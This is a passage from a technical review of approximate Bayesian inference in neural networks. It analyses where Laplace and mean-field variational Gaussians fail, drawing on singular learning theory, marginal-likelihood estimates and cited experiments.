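Σ = U₁(Λ + αI)⁻¹U₁ᵀ + (1/α) U₂U₂ᵀ

Each sample is therefore the MAP estimate plus an image part and an independent kernel part. The data affect the image part but not the kernel part. In the kernel, the Gaussian is the prior recentred at the MAP estimate.

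The argument about underfitting depends on how the kernel part affects each kind of prediction. Linearised Laplace replaces the network with its first-order expansion, f(θ*) + J(θ − θ*). Since J multiplied by the kernel part is zero, only the image part affects the training outputs. For regression, the variance of the linearised output at a training input never exceeds the noise variance. Sampled Laplace runs the original network, so the kernel part also affects the training outputs.

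The size of this effect depends on the second derivatives of the output. To second order, a kernel step v changes an output by ½vᵀBv, where B is the matrix of that output's second derivatives within the kernel. Averaged over the Gaussian, the change has

mean = tr(B) / (2α) and variance = tr(B²) / (2α²)

In the two-weight network the kernel has one dimension and B is −1, so with α = 0.1 the mean shift is −5 and the standard deviation is about 7. The actual shift is smaller because of the ReLU, which this expansion ignores. In a network with hundreds of thousands of flat directions, positive and negative entries of B may cancel in the mean, but not in the variance, which sums their squares. Halving α doubles both the mean shift and the standard deviation.

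Roy and colleagues say they prove that the kernel causes the underfitting. Their derivation proves that the kernel part doesn't affect linearised Laplace, but not that it must harm the original network. That depends on B, which can be zero. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can change by any amount without affecting the output.

They also prove that the weights with the same training outputs as the MAP network form a smooth surface whose tangent plane is the kernel. The proof needs J to have full rank, and they assume a lower bound that guarantees this at all weights. No ordinary network with hidden layers satisfies this assumption. For example, J is zero in the two-weight network whenever w₂ is negative. But the result is local, so J only needs to have full rank near the MAP estimate.

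Their experiments provide the causal evidence missing from the derivation. They fitted a sine curve with a network of two hidden layers of ten units, small enough that they could compute the exact GGN, and sampled separately from its kernel and image. The excess uncertainty at the training inputs came from the kernel samples. A small convolutional network that separated two clusters of points behaved the same way.

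Roy and colleagues also varied the dimension of the kernel. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and built the GGN from subsets of the training images of different sizes. Each image adds at most C to the rank, so a larger subset leaves a smaller kernel. The training accuracy of the sampled networks rose steadily as the kernel shrank. In the main text, they describe this as the effect of more training data, although in the appendix they describe subsampling the sum that forms the GGN.

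This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the kernel is the cause. Each additional image adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to the precision, so the variance falls or stays the same in every direction, both inside the kernel and outside it. Sampled networks would probably fit better with more images even if the kernel weren't the cause of the poor fit. The experiment with separate samples is therefore better evidence, though it used much smaller problems.

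The sharp division into kernel and image is also an idealisation. One network in Roy and colleagues' benchmarks has 44,000 weights, and MNIST has 60,000 training images with ten outputs each. By that count the data could fix every weight, yet sampled Laplace still fitted this network badly. Rescaling makes some directions exactly flat, and many more are nearly flat. The Gaussian's variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is 1/(λ + α), so a direction with λ much smaller than α is effectively flat. The computation also enlarges the kernel, because Roy and colleagues found the leading eigenvectors with 2,000 steps of the Lanczos algorithm and gave all other directions the prior variance.

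### Equal functions with unequal posterior densities

Under a Gaussian prior, the exact posterior does not assign the same density to all weights that express the same function. Roy and colleagues assume that it does, and criticise Gaussian approximations for failing to do so.

In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and so have the same likelihood. But the prior depends on w₁² + w₂², which is 2, 4.25 and 100.01 respectively. With α = 0.1, the posterior density at (2, 0.5) is 89% of the density at (1, 1), and at (10, 0.1) it is 0.7%. No proper posterior could satisfy the premise here, because the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is infinitely long and a constant density along it would give an infinite total. Roy and colleagues remark that the Laplace Gaussian isn't invariant when α is positive, but they don't apply this point to the posterior that the Gaussian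 approximates.

The premise of equal posterior densities does hold for reparameterisations that leave the sum of squared weights unchanged, such as reordering hidden units. Under rescaling, the likelihood is constant along the curve, so the posterior density changes only as fast as the prior does. The Gaussian's density changes far faster. With β = 1,000, the GGN-based Gaussian's density at (2, 0.5) is roughly e⁻¹²⁵ times its peak, while the posterior density there has fallen by only 11%. The explanation of underfitting requires only that the Gaussian's samples leave the set of good weights, not that the posterior densities are equal.

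Neither the Hessian nor the GGN is invariant under reparameterisation, as Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017. If a linear change of weights with matrix S leaves all outputs unchanged, the GGN at the new weights is S⁻ᵀ GGN S⁻¹. The prior's contribution αI does not change, so S does not map one Laplace Gaussian to the other. At a point (w₁, w₂) on the curve, the steep eigenvalue is β(w₁² + w₂²), and a step of length t in the kernel gives an output of 1 − t²/(w₁² + w₂²) while w₂ stays positive. The table applies these formulas to three weight pairs that give the same function.

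| Weights | Steep eigenvalue of the GGN | Output one standard deviation away, with w₁ decreasing |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2β | −4.0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25β | −1.35 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100β | 0.90 |

So the quality of the samples can depend on a choice that has no effect on the trained network's predictions. An exact MAP estimate removes this ambiguity, because the prior density is higher at (1, 1) than at any other point on the curve. The ambiguity returns when training stops early, or when the weight decay is weaker than the prior used for the Laplace approximation.

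### More data and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The standard theoretical defence of Gaussian posteriors is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. It assumes that the data are N independent draws from the model with weights θ₀, that the model is smooth with a fixed number of weights, and that the prior density is continuous and positive at θ₀. It also assumes that θ₀ is identifiable, meaning that no other weights give the same distribution over the data, and that the Fisher information matrix I(θ₀) has only positive eigenvalues. For the usual losses, this matrix is the GGN per example, averaged over the data distribution. Under these assumptions and a further mild condition that lets the data rule out distant weights, the posterior approaches, in total variation, a Gaussian with mean equal to the maximum-likelihood estimate and covariance I(θ₀)⁻¹/N. This means that the largest difference between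 the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event tends to zero.

After N observations, the posterior extends about 1/√N from its centre. The quadratic term of the log-likelihood is N times a squared distance, so it stays of order one, while the cubic term is N times a cubed distance, or about 1/√N, and vanishes as N grows. The Gaussian approximation therefore becomes accurate only if the posterior narrows in every direction. Along a flat direction, distances stay as large as the prior allows, and the higher-order terms never become negligible.

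Networks violate both conditions on θ₀. Reordering hidden units gives different weights with the same function, but these copies are isolated points, so the posterior could still be Gaussian near each of them. Rescaling is worse because it gives a continuous family of weights with the same function. In the two-weight network, the derivative of the output along (w₁, −w₂) is zero at every x, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue unless both weights are zero. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) states the same result for feedforward ReLU networks in general, at all nontrivial weights.

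More data can therefore make the approximation worse. As β grows, the valley around w₁w₂ = 1 narrows but does not get shorter. The Gaussian also narrows, but around the tangent line, so it overlaps less and less with the posterior. The tangent stays within one valley width of the curve only up to about 1.4 β^(−1/4) from the MAP estimate. For β = 1,000 this distance is 0.25, and about 6% of the GGN-based Gaussian's probability lies within it. With ten thousand times as much data, only 0.6% would. The total variation distance between the Gaussian and the posterior tends to 1, its largest possible value, rather than to 0 as it would if the theorem applied.

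The theorem also assumes a fixed number of weights, which is unrealistic when a network has more weights than examples. Statisticians have studied the Laplace expansion for growing numbers of parameters, and *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions* (2024) attributes much of this progress to model selection. But a Laplace expansion of any order needs a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. The prior adds some curvature in flat directions, but the amount stays the same however large N becomes, so the posterior never narrows along them.

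### Singular learning theory and the product of two weights

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes what happens when a model fails either of the two conditions on θ₀. It calls such models singular and all others regular. The posterior of a singular model differs from any normal distribution, according to *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) stresses that the posterior can be far from Gaussian even where the set of true weights is smooth, with no crossings or corners, like the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

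The theory is mainly about the free energy, F = −log p(D). For a regular model with K weights, F grows as

F = N S + (K/2) log N + a bounded remainder

where S is the average of −log of the true probabilities, a score no model can beat on average. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the second term as a volume. The posterior occupies a ball of radius about 1/√N, the prior probability of that ball is proportional to N^(−K/2), and minus its logarithm is (K/2) log N.

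In a singular model, more of the prior probability lies close to the truth than the number of weights suggests. Let Δ(θ) be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the distribution that the weights θ give, and let V(ε) be the prior probability that Δ(θ) is at most ε. For small ε, V behaves as a constant times ε^c (log 1/ε)^(m−1). The exponent c is the learning coefficient, also known as the real log canonical threshold, and m is its multiplicity. (The literature writes λ for the coefficient, but λ already stands for eigenvalues.) Weights with Δ well above 1/N contribute almost nothing to p(D), so p(D) is roughly e^(−NS) V(1/N), and

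F = N S + c log N − (m − 1) log log N + a bounded remainder

A regular model has c = K/2 and m = 1. In a singular model c is at most K/2 and often smaller.

The smallest interesting case is f(x) = abx, where the true function is zero. Let the noise variance and the average of x² both be 1. Then Δ = a²b²/2, which is zero along both axes rather than at a single point. To find c and m, take a and b uniform between −1 and 1. Then P(a²b² ≤ ε) = P(|ab| ≤ √ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so c = ½ and m = 2. For functions that are products of powers, *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) gives a rule that avoids the integral. Each variable contributes the reciprocal of its power, which here is ½ for both a and b. The smallest reciprocal is c, and the number of times it occurs is m.

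The free energy therefore grows as ½ log N − log log N beyond NS, compared with log N for a regular model with two weights. The log log N term comes from the origin, where the axes cross. The multiplicity is 1 at any other point on an axis, so the share of the posterior near the origin slowly grows with N. The average KL divergence from the truth to the exact Bayesian prediction is about c/N, which is 1/(2N) here, half the value for the regular model.

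This model can be solved exactly with a Gaussian prior of precision 1 and the noise in the data averaged out. The first row of the table gives the exact value of F − NS, and the other rows give approximations.

| Calculation of F − NS | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.15 | 5.10 |
| Singular formula, ½ log N − log log N | 2.38 | 4.28 |
| Regular formula, log N | 9.21 | 13.82 |
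| Laplace approximation at the origin | 0 | 0 |
| Best mean-field Gaussian | 4.12 | 6.41 |

The singular formula leaves out a constant, but it grows by 1.90 between the two columns, close to the exact 1.94. The regular formula grows too much, by 4.61, and the Laplace approximation grows too little. The Laplace approximation is centred at the origin, where the data loss has no curvature, so the Gaussian equals the prior and the estimate stays the same however much data there is. Noise in real data moves the MAP estimate slightly off the origin, and the Laplace value then grows as ¼ log N, which is half the correct leading term.

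The mean-field Gaussian gives the right coefficient of log N in this example and misses only the log log N term. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes that, in singular models generally, the coefficient of log N differs between the variational and the exact free energy.

For realistic networks the learning coefficient is rarely known. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) lists models for which mathematicians have derived results, including deep linear networks and convolutional ReLU networks. The coefficient also depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows in practice. Watanabe therefore estimated the free energy by sampling from a flatter posterior, obtained by raising the likelihood to the power 1/log N. The total loss averaged over these samples exceeds its minimum by about c log N. *Singular Geometry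 of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) applies the theory to low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune language models. This method trains the product of two thin matrices, so it has the same structure as ab.

### Laplace estimates of the marginal likelihood

These errors matter in practice because p(D), the marginal likelihood, is a popular criterion for choosing between networks and for setting α. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that a wrong asymptotic formula for it can lead to wrong choices between models. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses the regular formula directly, with its (K/2) log N. The Laplace estimate keeps the curvature. With the GGN and a Gaussian prior, it simplifies to

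log p(D) ≈ log p(D | θ*) − (α/2)|θ*|² − ½ Σ log(1 + λᵢ/α)

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues λᵢ of the GGN. A direction with λ = 0 contributes nothing to the last term. The Laplace estimate therefore doesn't penalise exactly flat directions, while BIC penalises every weight equally.

For a smooth valley, at least one with a single flat direction, the Laplace approximation can give a tolerable estimate of the marginal likelihood p(D) even when its Gaussian is useless for sampling. In the two-weight ReLU network with α = 0.1 and plentiful data, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.5 with the full Hessian and 2.1 with the GGN, and both versions have the correct ½ log N growth. The same Gaussians give mean outputs of −0.6 and −1.9, respectively, for a target of 1.

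Other errors grow with the size of the network. A hidden layer of 128 units has 128! orderings, each with its own copy of the posterior peak, and the Laplace estimate includes only one of these peaks. This alone lowers the estimate of log p(D) by about 496 per layer. The error would cancel in comparisons between networks of the same shape, but it biases comparisons against wider ones.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem of multiple peaks with a one-parameter model. Observations come from a Gaussian with mean sin w, and the prior for w is uniform between −a and a. Widening the prior adds equally good peaks, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate covers only one peak, so it falls in proportion to 1/a and could lead a user to choose far too narrow a prior.

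They then tested the Laplace estimate on 25 convolutional and residual networks of different depths and widths, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each of several fixed prior precisions, they compared the networks' ranking by estimated marginal likelihood with their ranking by test accuracy. The correlation was positive at a precision of 100 and became increasingly negative as the precision fell to 0.1 and 0.001, while the accuracies hardly changed. The formula above explains the estimate's sensitivity to the precision. Lowering α from 100 to 0.001 subtracts a further ½ log 100,000, or about 5.8, from the estimated log marginal likelihood for every direction whose eigenvalue is well above 100, so the estimate falls more for networks with more such directions. Directions with smaller eigenvalues also begin to lower the estimate as α falls.

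Some of these problems do not come from the Gaussian approximation. The marginal likelihood is the probability that the prior would generate the data, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong quantity for predicting how well a trained network generalises. Their clearest example is a regression on sines and cosines, which is linear in its weights, so the Laplace approximation is exact. They generated 100 points from a curve with nine frequencies. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for a model with three frequencies and 28.9 for a model with all nine, although the larger model fitted the true curve much better. The smaller model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were about 297 points. They propose scoring only the later data, after conditioning on the earlier data. This conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy at every prior precision they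 tried.

Researchers still use the method despite this criticism. Arbel and colleagues accept that the estimate covers a single peak and depends strongly on the prior variance, but still consider the marginal likelihood a reasonable basis for model selection. *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* (2024) uses the marginal likelihood to decide which weights to remove from a network, and describes the Laplace approximation to it as effective. Lotfi and colleagues' results partly support this view, because the correlation across all 25 networks became positive when they optimised the prior precision instead of fixing it. But among the plain convolutional networks, the correlation stayed negative when they optimised one precision for the whole network.

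## Variational Gaussians in solvable models and controlled experiments

The reverse KL divergence penalises a Gaussian that extends beyond the weights that fit the data, as the Laplace Gaussian often does. But mean-field variational inference makes a different error by treating the weights as independent. If a model is linear in its weights and has Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, its exact posterior is Gaussian, so any error in the mean-field fit comes from leaving out the correlations between weights.

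### A harmonic mean of the exact variances

Let the exact posterior have mean μ, covariance Σ and precision matrix A = Σ⁻¹, and let the mean-field Gaussian have mean m and variances s₁, …, s_K. The reverse KL divergence between them is

KL = ½ [ (μ − m)ᵀA(μ − m) + Σᵢ Aᵢᵢsᵢ − Σᵢ log sᵢ ] + constant

The first term is smallest at m = μ, so the fitted mean is exact. Setting the derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero gives 1/sᵢ = Aᵢᵢ, so sᵢ is the variance weight i would have if all the other weights were known.

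Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, rewrite this in terms of the eigenvalues δₖ of Σ. If vₖᵢ is the i-th component of the k-th unit eigenvector, then

1/sᵢ = Σₖ vₖᵢ²/δₖ, with Σₖ vₖᵢ² = 1

Each mean-field variance is therefore a weighted harmonic mean of the exact eigenvalues. The exact variance of the same weight is their arithmetic mean with the same coefficients, Σₖ vₖᵢ²δₖ. The harmonic mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean and depends most strongly on the smallest eigenvalues.

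In the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with prior precision 1 on each weight, 100 observations at x = (1, 1) with noise variance 1 give the posterior precision matrix [[101, 100], [100, 101]]. The posterior covariance Σ has eigenvalue 1/201 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), while the mean-field variances s₁ and s₂ are both 1/101. The variance of the prediction at x is xᵀΣx under the exact posterior and s₁x₁² + s₂x₂² under the mean-field Gaussian.

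| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field / exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.00995 | 0.0198 | 1.99 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 |

The data tightly constrain the sum of the two weights but barely constrain their difference. Under the exact posterior, an error in one weight comes with an opposite error in the other, so the sum is nearly certain. The mean-field approximation treats these errors as independent, so they don't cancel. Its variance for the sum is therefore twice the exact value, even though its variance for each weight is about 50 times too small. The mean-field fit to the two-weight network in the first section made the same two mistakes.

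Ill-conditioning matters for the mean-field fit in this model, although it doesn't affect the accuracy of the Laplace approximation. The mean-field fit would be exact too if the eigenvalues were equal, or if the eigenvectors lay along the weight axes, even with very unequal eigenvalues.

### Predictions on data like the training data

The usual rule that mean-field inference is overconfident holds for the weights, and for predictions when test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. In the example, the average predictive variance over such inputs is about 50 times too small. But test inputs usually resemble the training inputs, and Odgers and colleagues show that mean-field predictions are then underconfident.

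Their argument uses the ratio of mean-field to exact predictive variance. The average of this ratio over the eigenvectors of the exact covariance is always 1, because the ratios sum to the trace of AS, where S is the diagonal matrix of the sᵢ, and this trace is Σᵢ Aᵢᵢsᵢ = K. Odgers and colleagues write that they have no intuitive explanation for this. A simple one is that if the average were above or below 1, multiplying every variance by a common factor would lower the KL divergence, so the fit could not have been optimal. The same reasoning applies to any family of Gaussians that contains all rescaled versions of its members, such as families that allow correlations within each layer.

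Any underestimate along one eigenvector therefore requires an overestimate along another. With a prior of equal variance in all directions, the direction of smallest posterior variance is the one in which the training inputs vary most, and there the mean-field variance is never below the exact one. Averaged over the training inputs, the excess is

mean-field − exact = (ασ²/N) (trace Σ − trace S)

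where α is the prior precision and σ² the noise variance. The right-hand side is never negative, because no mean-field variance exceeds the exact variance of the same weight. So the variance that mean-field inference removes from the weights determines how much it adds to the predictions at the training inputs.

Along an eigenvector, the overestimate can reach a factor of K but no more, because the K ratios are positive and sum to K. With two weights, the variance is therefore at most doubled. Odgers and colleagues study the opposite extreme, a space with many dimensions in which all inputs lie along the diagonal (1, …, 1). They state that, as the number of dimensions grows, the mean-field predictive variance returns to its prior value, as if there were no data. In their proof, they treat the smallest eigenvalue δ as fixed, which requires the length of the inputs to stay bounded. If each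 input coordinate keeps its size instead, the inputs get longer and the variance does not return to its prior value, but it still exceeds the exact variance by a factor that grows with the dimension.

Lowering the temperature can correct the overestimate. A cold posterior is the exact posterior density raised to the power 1/T, with T below 1, and renormalised. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the covariance by T and leaves the mean unchanged, and the mean-field fit changes in the same way. (Raising only the likelihood to this power would also move the mean.) The table extends the example above to more weights. The 100 training inputs still lie along the diagonal and have the same length as (1, 1), so the exact predictive variance is 0.00995 at the training inputs and 2 at any perpendicular input of the same length. The mean-field variance is the same for both.

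| Weights | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it at the training input | Temperature that corrects it at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 101 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.055 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| 1,024 | 1.67 | 0.0059 | 1.2 |

Odgers and colleagues found this pattern when they measured test negative log-likelihood with 2 and 1,024 weights, averaged over 10,000 repetitions. For inputs along the training direction, the best temperature was below 1. It was much lower with 1,024 weights, where the uncorrected mean-field Gaussian predicted far worse than the MAP weights alone. For inputs at right angles to the training direction, the best temperature was above 1 with 2 weights and close to 1 with 1,024.

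They then fitted smooth curves as weighted sums of fixed bumps, a model that is nonlinear in the input but linear in the weights. The exact uncertainty band was nearly the same with 16 bumps as with 1,024. The mean-field band was close to the exact one with 16 bumps but far too wide with 1,024. On standard regression datasets, they used 500 bumps and held out the extreme values of one input feature as unfamiliar data. They looked for the temperature that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones. By every divergence they tried, this temperature was below 1 for the training data and for ordinary test data. For the held-out extremes it was higher, often above 1. Therefore, no single temperature can correct a mean-field Gaussian for all inputs. The excess width of mean-field predictions is also only one of several proposed explanations of why cold posteriors predict better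 in deep learning.

### Redundant weights and wide networks

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, solve almost the same model and ask what the redundant weights cost. Their model predicts the average of K weights, and the prior variance of each weight is proportional to K, so that the prior over predictions is the same for every K. If the prediction has prior variance 1, its variance after N observations is

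exact: 1/(1 + N/σ²), mean-field: 1/(1 + N/(Kσ²))

So mean-field inference leaves as much uncertainty as exact inference would after only N/K observations. With their settings of N = 10 and σ² = 0.059, the exact variance is 0.0058, while the mean-field variance is 0.37 for 100 weights and 0.85 for 1,000. The mean prediction should stay exact by the derivation above, but their formula for the optimum mistakenly shrinks the mean towards the prior as well.

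They trace the effect to invariances, which are changes of the weights that leave the likelihood the same. In this model, these are the changes that preserve the sum of the weights. They compare the mean-field Gaussian with a second distribution, built by averaging the Gaussian approximation of the likelihood over all such changes before multiplying by the prior. Both fit the data equally well, but the mean-field Gaussian has the larger KL divergence from the prior, and they call the difference the invariance gap. The gap is zero when the mean-field Gaussian equals the prior, and about 2.1 for each weight after the first when it predicts exactly as the true posterior does. In this example, the expected log-likelihood can exceed its value under the prior by at most about 171. With more than about 83 weights, the gap is larger than this, so a Gaussian that predicts this way cannot be the optimum.

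Kurle and colleagues also show that each unit of a network has invariances of this kind, but they have no efficient way to compute the gap there. The firmest result for networks is a theorem by Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*. It assumes a Gaussian likelihood, independent standard Gaussian priors with the usual scaling by width, and an odd activation function with bounded slope, such as tanh. Under these assumptions, for any fixed dataset and any depth, the predictions of the optimal mean-field Gaussian converge to those of the prior as the width M of the hidden layers grows, while those of the exact posterior do not.

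With one hidden layer, the proof for the mean prediction is short. The prior is itself a mean-field Gaussian, so the optimum must have at least as high a lower bound as the prior has. It follows that its KL divergence from the prior is below a constant that depends on the data but not on M. This divergence includes half the sum of the squared means, so it limits how far the means can move from zero. Because the incoming and outgoing weights of a hidden unit are independent, the mean output is a sum of products of two means, and for an odd activation each product is zero if all the means are zero. With D inputs, this gives

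|mean output at x| ≤ 2 (1 + ‖x‖/√D) KL/√M

Producing an output of a given size thus requires a KL divergence that grows at least as fast as √M, while the possible gain in likelihood stays the same. The exact posterior avoids this problem. In a network with one hidden layer, every weight has posterior mean zero, because reversing the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. The exact posterior therefore fits the data entirely through the dependence between incoming and outgoing weights. The mean-field Gaussian leaves out this dependence, so it can get the mean prediction wrong in a network, whereas in a linear model it gets only the variance wrong.

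Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary width, but the effect appeared at smaller widths than the bounds require. On a dataset of two points with targets −1 and 1, the mean prediction came within about 0.01 of the prior's mean once the width exceeded 1,000. On two real regression datasets and several synthetic ones, the error of tanh networks increased with width. More data weaken the effect, since the bound on the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of observations.

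For activation functions that are not odd, such as ReLU, Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which the optimal mean prediction stays away from the prior at any width. A ReLU network about four million units wide fitted that dataset, but a similar network stayed close to the prior on the two points. On their other datasets, wider ReLU networks also tended to fit worse, but they did not clearly approach the prior. The theorem therefore explains underfitting better in tanh networks than in the ReLU networks that most practitioners use.

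In networks of moderate width, a variational fit can reduce the KL penalty by disabling some of the units. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted a mean-field Gaussian to a network of 50 tanh units on a small dataset of Boston house prices. For 39 of the units, the fitted distribution of the outgoing weight was concentrated near zero, and those of the incoming weights matched the prior. When the outgoing weight is near zero, the incoming weights have almost no effect on the output, so returning them to the prior removes their KL penalty with little change to the fit. Under a prior of variance 1, an outgoing weight with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.1 to the KL divergence. The unit's 14 incoming weights (13 inputs and a bias) would add at least 25 if the data had narrowed each to a standard deviation of 0.1.

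Poor optimisation didn't cause the pruning. Trippe and Turner generated data from a network with weights drawn from the prior and started the fit at the true weights with small variances. Many units still became inactive, though fewer did with more data. With few observations, the exact posterior should be wide for most outgoing weights, not concentrated at zero. During training on the housing data, the variational objective kept improving while the fit to the training set got worse.

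It is less clear how much pruning harms predictions. Trippe and Turner compared the mean-field fit with a simpler one that prevents pruning by giving all weights the same fixed variance, chosen on validation data. The simpler fit was clearly better on a yacht dataset, with a test log-likelihood of −0.70 against −1.00, but the two were about equal within their errors on the other five datasets. Gaussians with full covariance within each layer usually did worse than both, but this isn't a fair test of whether modeling correlations helps, because Trippe and Turner couldn't use the same noise-reduction technique to fit the full-covariance Gaussians.

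### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two ways for an approximation to fail. The family may contain no good approximation, or it may contain one that the objective does not select. They prove that a mean-field Gaussian fails in the first way when the network has one hidden layer of ReLUs. Let p and q be two inputs such that the line between them passes through the origin, and let r be a point on it that is closer to the origin than either. Then

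Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

The same bound holds if the line crosses a coordinate plane at a right angle and r is closer to that plane than p and q are. If the network is nearly certain at two clusters of data on opposite sides of the origin, it must be nearly certain everywhere between them. A different prior or a better optimiser cannot help, because the theorem applies to every mean-field Gaussian.

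The reason is visible with the first-layer weights fixed. The output variance is then Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) ReLU(aᵢ)² + Var(b), where wᵢ is the outgoing weight of unit i, aᵢ is its input and b is the output bias. Each aᵢ is linear in x, so each term is convex in x, and so is their sum. The variance therefore can't be higher between two points than at both of them. Correlations between outgoing weights would add cross terms, some of them negative, which could make the variance higher there. Randomness in the first layer adds a part that is not convex, but Foong and colleagues show that this part is limited too.

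Exact inference does make a network less certain between clusters of data. In an experiment with two clusters of points in the plane and a network of 50 hidden units, long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave almost identical results to the network's infinite-width limit, whose posterior can be computed. Both were much less certain between the clusters than at them, while the mean-field network was equally confident in both places.

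Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Liberty or Depth* (2020) that depth makes up for independent weights. This is right as a claim about what the mean-field family contains, and Foong and colleagues prove a version of it themselves. They show that with two hidden layers of ReLUs, a mean-field Gaussian can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily closely. In their construction, the early layers are almost deterministic and the last hidden layer has two units. One unit carries the mean, and the other outputs the desired standard deviation at each x. The second unit's outgoing weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so its contribution to the network's output has the desired variance.

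Training does not necessarily find such a solution. Foong and colleagues divided the standard deviation under exact inference in the infinite-width limit by the mean-field standard deviation, at 300 points on a line through both clusters. Mean-field networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap and somewhat underconfident at the data, as in the linear model, and adding layers did not help. They also started the optimisation from a mean-field Gaussian that already had the correct uncertainty in the gap, and optimising the lower bound removed that uncertainty, so the objective is at least partly responsible for the overconfidence.

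*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) continues the defence of depth with an experiment. With 100 units per layer, a mean-field network with one hidden layer showed little extra uncertainty between clusters of data, and one with three layers showed a good deal, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. However, the experiment considered temperatures between 0.1 and 100 to balance the prior against the data, so it shows what a deep mean-field Gaussian can do when tuned and is weaker evidence about what it does under the stated posterior. *Understanding Approximation* also stresses that it uses much larger models and datasets than Foong and colleagues, who mostly studied small regression problems.

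One of Foong and colleagues' experiments does use real data. It tests active learning, which repeatedly labels the point about which the model is most uncertain. They started with 5 labelled points from a 14-dimensional dataset on ship engines, added 50 more, and compared active learning with choosing points at random. The table gives the test error, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of about 1.

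| Hidden layers | Mean-field, most uncertain points | Mean-field, random points | Exact limit, most uncertain points | Exact limit, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network chose no points from many clusters, including those nearest the origin, and performed far worse than it did with random points. Adding layers closes this gap, but partly because the results with random points get worse. Mean-field uncertainty does not give close to the threefold improvement of exact inference in the infinite-width limit at any depth.

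### Collapse onto one mode

The failures described so far can all occur around a single peak of the posterior, but a network's posterior has many peaks. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* that, under certain conditions, a mean-field fit must concentrate on one peak. Their theorem covers every approximation with independent coordinates, so replacing each weight's Gaussian with a more flexible distribution does not avoid the problem.

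Suppose the posterior is a mixture of two components, one with w₁ and w₂ both negative and the other with both positive. If an approximation with independent weights gives positive probability to both quadrants, it also gives positive probability to the quadrant where w₁ > 0 and w₂ < 0, because its probability is the product of P(w₁ > 0) and P(w₂ < 0), which are both positive. The posterior has no probability there, so the reverse KL divergence is infinite. Any approximation with independent weights and a finite divergence therefore lies entirely in one of the posterior's two quadrants.

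Real components overlap a little, so let each have at most a probability ε outside its own quadrant. The fitted distribution can then afford some probability in the mixed quadrants, but no more than t = (log 2 + KL)/log(1/ε), where KL is the smallest divergence that independent weights can achieve. If t is at most ½, the probability that the fit gives to the less favoured of the two quadrants is at most

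(1 − t − √(1 − 2t))/2

For two equally likely Gaussians of variance 1 centred at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), ε is 0.0027. Covering just one of them gives a divergence of at most log 2, so t is at most 0.23, and the neglected quadrant gets at most 1.8% of the probability instead of half. With centres at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), the bound weakens to about 11%.

The choice between components can also be unstable. If the components don't overlap and each has independent weights, the fit switches from covering only the first to covering only the second when the first's share of the posterior drops from 51% to 49%. Sheng and colleagues propose rotating the coordinates as part of the fit. In the example, a 45-degree rotation puts both centres on one axis, and a distribution with independent coordinates can then cover both if it is allowed two peaks along that axis. They leave mixtures with more than two components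 to future work.

For a neural network, collapse onto one peak reduces the predictive uncertainty only when the missing peaks give different predictions. Peaks that differ only in the order of the hidden units represent the same function, so a fit loses nothing by covering just one of them. Trippe and Turner make a similar remark about the symmetries of networks.

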